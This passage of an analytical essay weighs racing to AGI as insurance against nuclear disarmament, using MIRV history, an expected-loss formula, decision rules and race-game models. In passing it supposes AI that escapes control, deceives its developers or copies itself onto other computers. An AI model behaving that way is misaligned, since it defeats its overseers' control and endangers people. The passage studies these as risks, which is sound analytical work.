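If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up its own missiles and still leaves the enemy with 500, but with three warheads per missile, whoever fires first wins the exchange. Both sides then have a reason to fire early in a crisis. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles that could carry ten warheads each, enough to aim two warheads at every one of the 1,054 American silos and have more than 900 left.

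Soviet planners may have had defensive motives too. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) argues that a 1969 decision committed the Soviet Union to retaliating after absorbing an attack, and that multiple warheads suited this plan. A few surviving missiles can do far more damage if each carries several warheads. But American officials could see only the weapons, and Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported their warning that the SS-9, an earlier Soviet missile, would seriously threaten American silos if it carried multiple warheads.

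Historians and officials have mostly judged the decision not to ban multiple warheads harshly. South Asian Voices' *Review of “The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting”* summarises the view of the Russian experts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin that these warheads were profoundly bad for stability between the superpowers. Krepon (2016) quotes a verdict that refusing to ban them was "the key decision" in the arms talks that produced the treaty, and that it harmed American security, but also that President Nixon probably could not have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defence.

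The Heritage Foundation's *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race* blames the treaty instead, arguing that the lack of American defences encouraged the Soviets to build more offensive weapons. That may explain some of the later growth, but both countries were working on multiple warheads before they signed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* explains that the United States eventually decided to return its silo missiles to one warhead each, officially to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. Now that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, has expired, CSIS's article calls for putting multiple warheads back as a "near-term hedge".

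Racing to AGI most resembles adding multiple warheads in that each side's insurance can look like preparation for attack, and can outlast the danger that justified it. But multiple warheads directly protected the ability to retaliate, whereas AGI would do so only if it helped to design better defences or weapons. The same risks can arise for people who would rather strengthen nuclear forces than race, since adding warheads is one way to do that.

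Multiple warheads also mainly threatened silos. Submarines kept both sides' deterrents secure, which may help explain why the silos' vulnerability never led to war. A state that feared that AI could also find its submarines might be much quicker to panic. On the other hand, engineers could calculate what an accurate warhead would do to a silo, while nobody can yet calculate what AGI would do to a deterrent, so leaders may be less willing to act on their fears.

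AI development is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons development. McNamara expected the United States to detect Soviet tests of multiple warheads about two years before the weapons were ready. According to the Modern War Institute article, specially equipped aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. An AGI race would also add the risk of losing control of the AI. The Cold War is no guide to that risk, because warheads can't copy themselves or pursue their own goals.

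### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her volume with colleagues that moving quickly towards AGI could make war less likely. She thinks the main danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962, uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects the uncertainty to be worse with AI, because progress is hidden in data, code and private computer clusters, and companies may act in ways their governments don't intend.

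A shorter period of uncertainty would give states fewer chances to misjudge each other. In her view, AGI could then help by serving as "cognitive infrastructure" for governments. Before imposing a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and how the conflict might spread. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to start a war by mistake. This would work even if they distrusted each other's intentions, as long as they roughly agreed on what would happen next.

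Kreps thinks a single AGI under United Nations control is unrealistic. She suggests that governments and companies build separate simulation systems but follow common rules for testing them and reporting results. They could keep their models secret but let others follow their progress through published evaluations, tracking of computing power, hardware audits and measurements of energy use.

She anticipates several objections. AI systems could share the same false assumptions or make errors that build up over a chain of decisions, so she says armed forces should test them early and agree on what to do when they fail. A state that is open about its progress could also lose out to a secretive one, and she accepts that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She answers that states can become more open in small, verifiable steps, because even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

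Her point about secrecy is persuasive, but speed is a separate issue. Racing shortens the dangerous period but probably makes each year of it more dangerous. Suppose a slow path takes 15 years with a 0.2 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, and a fast path takes five years with a 1 per cent annual risk. The total risk is about 3 per cent on the slow path and 5 per cent on the fast one. With these assumed durations, the fast path is safer only if its annual risk is less than three times that of the slow path.

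Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks too long given recent progress. If AGI is only a few years away, racing can't shorten the uncertain period by much. The uncertainty may also continue after AGI arrives, because governments could still disagree about what it can do or whether a rival has it.

Openness about AI progress would calm a rival only if it revealed something reassuring. If China could see the United States pulling steadily ahead, it would be less likely to misjudge American progress but more certain that time was running out. Burdette and Demelash think preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect a large, fast and lasting shift in power, and accurate information could strengthen that expectation. Openness would help more if it also showed that the leading country was limiting its AI or could not threaten its rival's nuclear forces.

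The race Kreps recommends is also very different from racing as insurance. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, while a state that races to avoid being disarmed has strong reasons to hide its best models and keep rivals from catching up. A government could publish evaluations, allow audits and agree on rules for simulations, as she proposes, without trying to reach AGI first.

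## Weighing the danger insured against and the danger added

Racing to AGI is worthwhile as insurance only if it prevents more expected loss than it adds. Conquest by a rival that can disarm its opponents' nuclear forces, an AI that escapes control, and a nuclear war are so different that people tend to argue about whichever frightens them most. A simple formula puts them on one scale and shows which disagreements matter.

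### The formula

Racing pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *m* × *M* + *w* × *W*

- *p* is the chance that a large AI lead could break nuclear deterrence.
- *d* is the amount by which racing lowers the chance that a rival gains such a lead.
- *L* is the loss if a rival gains the lead and deterrence breaks.
- *m* is the chance of losing control of AI that racing adds, and *M* is the loss if that happens.
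- *w* is the chance of nuclear war that racing adds, and *W* is the loss from such a war.

The left side is the cover and the right side is the premium.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1 and that racing cuts the rival's chance of gaining a large lead from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, so *d* is 0.3. If *L* is 1, the cover (*p* × *d* × *L*) is 0.03. If losing control of AI would be equally bad (*M* = 1) and racing adds no risk of war, racing adds more danger than it removes once it raises the risk of losing control by more than 3 percentage points.

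The limit moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Cover | Most loss-of-control risk racing can add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 3 points |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.15 | 15 points |
| *p* = 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.3 points |
| *d* = 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 point |
| *L* = 0.5, because the loser might recover | 0.015 | 1.5 points |
| *M* = 5, because extinction is worse than defeat | 0.03 | 0.6 points |
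| *w* = 0.01 and *W* = 1 | 0.03 | 2 points |
| *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.1 and *M* = 5 | 0.001 | 0.02 points |

The highest limit is 750 times the lowest, so two people can accept the formula and still disagree completely about racing.

The value of *d* cannot exceed the chance that the rival would gain a large lead if the state held back. For the United States, which is ahead of China in AI, that chance may be far below 40 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, even a race that removed it entirely would provide cover of only 0.005, so racing could add at most half a percentage point of risk before it did more harm than good.

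Protecting nuclear forces directly lowers *p*. If better decoys and communications halved it to 0.05, the limit in the basic example would fall from 3 points to 1.5. A state that has already bought this protection therefore has less reason to race.

*M* depends partly on whose lives a government counts. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a government that counted only American deaths would ignore about 24 of every 25 people an escaped AI might kill.

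### When the rival reacts

The basic example assumes that the rival does not respond to the state's racing. If the rival speeds up to match, *d* is zero and the state takes on the added danger for no benefit. If the rival reacts so strongly that its chance of gaining a large lead rises from 40 to 45 per cent, *d* is −0.05. Racing then makes the state more likely to be disarmed, and would be a mistake even if it added no other danger.

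A government will rarely know how its rival would react. If there were an even chance that the rival would match it, *d* would average 0.15, and racing could add at most 1.5 points of loss-of-control risk before the danger it added outweighed the danger it insured against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state that holds back can use threats or agreements to slow its rival, which would also make *d* smaller.

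Restraint is also dangerous, because it might leave a reckless rival ahead. In that case *m* can be negative, as in Carlsmith's example, where racing cut the risk by 10 points against a rival that was certain to rush.

That example assumed that the racing state always won. If it had only a 60 per cent chance of winning, the same figures would give a cut of 6 points instead of 10, and racing would reduce the risk only if the rival was more than 88 per cent likely to rush.

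When *m* is negative, racing can be worthwhile even if *p* is zero. But the state is then racing because its rival is careless, and it would have the same reason to race if its own submarines were perfectly safe. An advocate who relies on this argument needs evidence about Chinese safety practices rather than about sonar.

### Why the inputs depend on each other

*p* and *m* should be estimated for the same future because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, an AI able to break deterrence may also be the hardest to control. An easy mistake is to imagine an extraordinary AI that can find every submarine when estimating *p*, but something like today's models when estimating *m*.

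Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI cannot break deterrence, in which case racing adds 1 point of loss-of-control risk, and a 10 per cent chance that it can, in which case racing adds 25 points. The average added risk is 3.4 points, which is above the 3-point limit, so racing fails the test.

In the dangerous future, racing prevents 30 points of risk and adds 25, for a small net benefit, but the slight harm it does in the likelier future outweighs that benefit. If racing added more than 30 points in the dangerous future, it would do more harm than good however likely that future was. So persuading people that deterrence is fragile is not always enough to justify racing.

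The connection may be weaker than this. An AI that is very good at analysing sonar recordings might be unable to deceive the people who run it. If racing added only 5 points in the dangerous future, the average would be 1.4 points and racing would pass easily. The case for racing therefore depends as much on whether the AI that threatens submarines is a narrow tool or a general superintelligence as on whether it works.

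Control also affects the loss that the state is insuring against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country can dominate others with AI only while it controls that AI, and that a very rapid takeoff makes control harder. If a rival with a large lead would lose control of its AI half the time, it would conquer nobody in those cases, and the cover in the basic example would fall to 0.015. Those cases would still be terrible, but they belong in the calculation of *m*, and counting them as conquests too would count the same disaster twice.

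The risk of war is also linked to *p*, because a rival that thinks AI can break deterrence has more reason to attack before it is too late.

Formal models of the race often leave out such connections. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the danger from rushed AI development as independent of the reward for being first. They acknowledge that states might choose differently if larger rewards came with larger dangers.

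### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Nobody can measure *p* or *m*, so a government might look for a rule that doesn't need them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree on one such rule, that nobody should choose an action if another is at least as good in every possible future and better in some. This rule doesn't settle whether to race, because racing is better in some futures and worse in others.

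Advocates of insurance often appeal to the worst case. This reasoning follows a rule that decision theorists call maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option, you either receive 100 dollars or are shot. With the other, you receive either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second option looks sensible, because you give up little to avoid the risk of being shot.

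A state that races to AGI might lose control of its AI, start a nuclear war, or lose the race anyway and be conquered. A state that holds back might be conquered, or be wiped out with everyone else if a rival loses control of its AI. If extinction is the worst outcome, both choices have the same worst case, so they tie under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same result when it compares the worst cases of pausing and continuing AI development.

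The worst case of racing can look worse than the worst case of holding back if someone leaves out what other countries might do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the possible result of wrongly refusing to sign, and lost benefits and falling behind countries that don't comply as the possible results of wrongly halting. That comparison favours halting, and it is reasonable for a treaty that nearly everyone obeys, but it doesn't fit a state that holds back alone, because somebody else's AI could still kill its people.

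Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could win an argument by inventing a more horrible disaster. Racing as insurance might meet Gardiner's condition, but it does not meet Sunstein's.

A less extreme approach is to compare the chance of catastrophe in each future instead of the worst conceivable outcome. The table below uses invented numbers, treats all catastrophes as equally bad, and leaves out risks that the state's choice doesn't affect. If AI can break deterrence, holding back leaves a 40 per cent chance of conquest. Racing cuts this to 10 per cent, but adds 5 percentage points of loss-of-control risk if AI is easy to control and 50 if it is hard.

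| Future | Chance of catastrophe if the state races | Chance of catastrophe if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence holds | 1% | 0% |
| AI can break deterrence and is easy to control | 15% | 40% |
| AI can break deterrence and is hard to control | 60% | 40% |

Three common rules give different advice here:

- **Maximin.** The highest risk is 60 per cent for racing and 40 per cent for holding back, so the state should hold back.
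- **Minimax regret.** Regret is the gap between a choice and the best choice for the future that actually occurs. Racing could leave the state 20 points worse off than necessary, and holding back could leave it 25 points worse off. The state should race.
- **Expected value.** The answer depends on how likely each future is. If deterrence has a 90 per cent chance of holding and the other futures have 5 per cent each, racing carries an average risk of 4.65 per cent and holding back 4 per cent. The state should hold back.

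*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents both as ways to cope when nobody knows which future will occur. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies regret to the practical question of how to divide computing power before anyone knows how well safety research will work. It measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk, as in the example above.

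Under minimax regret, a future in which AGI is hard to control carries the same weight whether its probability is 50 per cent or one in a million. A government could therefore reverse the result by adding a far-fetched future to the list.

Treating every future as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how the futures are divided. With equal weights, racing is slightly safer, at 25.3 per cent against 26.7. But if someone splits the hard-to-control future into one in which the AI deceives its developers and one in which it copies itself onto other computers, there are four equally weighted futures, and racing is more dangerous, at 34 per cent against 30. Sunstein calls the equal-weights principle essentially arbitrary for a similar reason, which is that ignorance about probabilities is no evidence that they are equal.

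Complete ignorance is rare, however, and Sunstein suggests working out the break-even point when people can agree on a range. Suppose experts put *p* between 2 and 10 per cent, and the other inputs stay as in the basic example. The break-even point is then between 0.6 and 3 percentage points of added loss-of-control risk. A government that expects racing to add 5 points can reject it without knowing *p* exactly, and one that expects it to add 0.2 points can accept it. A better estimate of *p* is needed only if the expected increase falls between 0.6 and 3 points.

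A government can also look for a policy that does reasonably well in every future, such as Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy. Suppose that protecting nuclear forces without racing would cut the 40 per cent risk in the table to 20 per cent. This policy's worst risk would then be lower than that of either original choice, and its greatest regret would be only 5 points. Its greatest regret would still be the smallest of the three if it cut the risk only to 37 per cent. So in this example, modest protection is enough to make the three rules agree, as long as it adds no serious danger.

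### The "Suicide Region" model

Governments may race even when racing adds more danger than it insures against. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the "suicide region" described in the Lowy Institute's commentary. It starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are speeding up AI development, although finance theory predicts that investors will delay an irreversible project when it is very uncertain.

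In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The chance that the AGI is safe is π. A safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. An unsafe one costs each state *D*. The leader also pays *I* to build it. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

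The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

For example, let *V* be 100, π be 0.5, *I* be 10 and *S* be zero. The last row of the table shows a modified model in which the follower's decision to wait cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent.

| Case | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
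|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| *D* = 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |
| *D* = 2,000, and waiting lowers the risk | −960 | −800 | −160 |

When *D* rises from 200 to 2,000, both states lose far more on average, but leading is still better by 40. With *D* at 200, a state will deploy first if AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying it makes sense on its own merits only if it is worth more than 220. The suicide region lies between those values. With *D* at 2,000, its upper edge rises to 2,020, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region.

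This result depends on the assumption that waiting does not lower the risk, because if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AGI at the same moment. Tan also assumes that longer safety research makes AGI safer, but the comparison between leader and follower includes no extra time for that research. In the last row of the table, waiting does lower the risk, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. With these numbers, a state should wait whenever *D* is more than 400.

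In terms of the formula, Tan assumes that *m* is zero. That is reasonable for a rival that is certain to deploy at once, but it can't show that every rival is like that.

Abraham and colleagues model two states that can avoid the danger by both holding back. Hurrying by either state harms both. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second. If both states are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that hurries alone raises its chance to 80 per cent, which is worth 30. If the harm to each state is 20, each gains by hurrying. If it is 40, neither gains by hurrying as long as the other is careful, so restraint can last.

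But once the rival hurries, the state bears the shared cost whatever it does, so that cost cancels out, as in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues note that this could change if a second hurrying state made catastrophe more likely. In the example, the state would do better to hold back against a hurrying rival if hurrying too added more than 30 to the shared cost.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, assuming that nothing bad happens if neither side builds it. Mutual restraint can last when the risk of catastrophe is above 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, or above 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. A commenter replies that leaders who expect AI to let them live much longer might value winning more than this. A state that wants only insurance should value winning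 much less, and so should accept restraint at an even lower risk.

A rival may also slow down if the other side does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when enough companies compete, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. This resembles the suicide region. But according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, the model also predicts that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. States may not behave like companies, but the result shows that waiting can still help in a race that risks a shared catastrophe.

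Tan's model becomes more alarming if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 per cent chance. Leading is then worth an extra 20 to that state if *D* is 200, and an extra 200 if *D* is 2,000. Both states therefore hurry because they fear catastrophe, including the one that is wrong about its own safety. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards, for example by making the winner share them.

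The model also assumes that the follower has no second-strike capability. Tan sets the follower's share of the prize near zero because the winner of the race will dominate it completely. That amounts to assuming that deterrence has already failed, but a state racing as insurance is unsure whether it will. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep its independence and some of AGI's benefits, *S* is higher and the pressure to deploy first is weaker. In the example with *V* at 100, a follower that kept 40 per cent of the value would do exactly as well as the leader.
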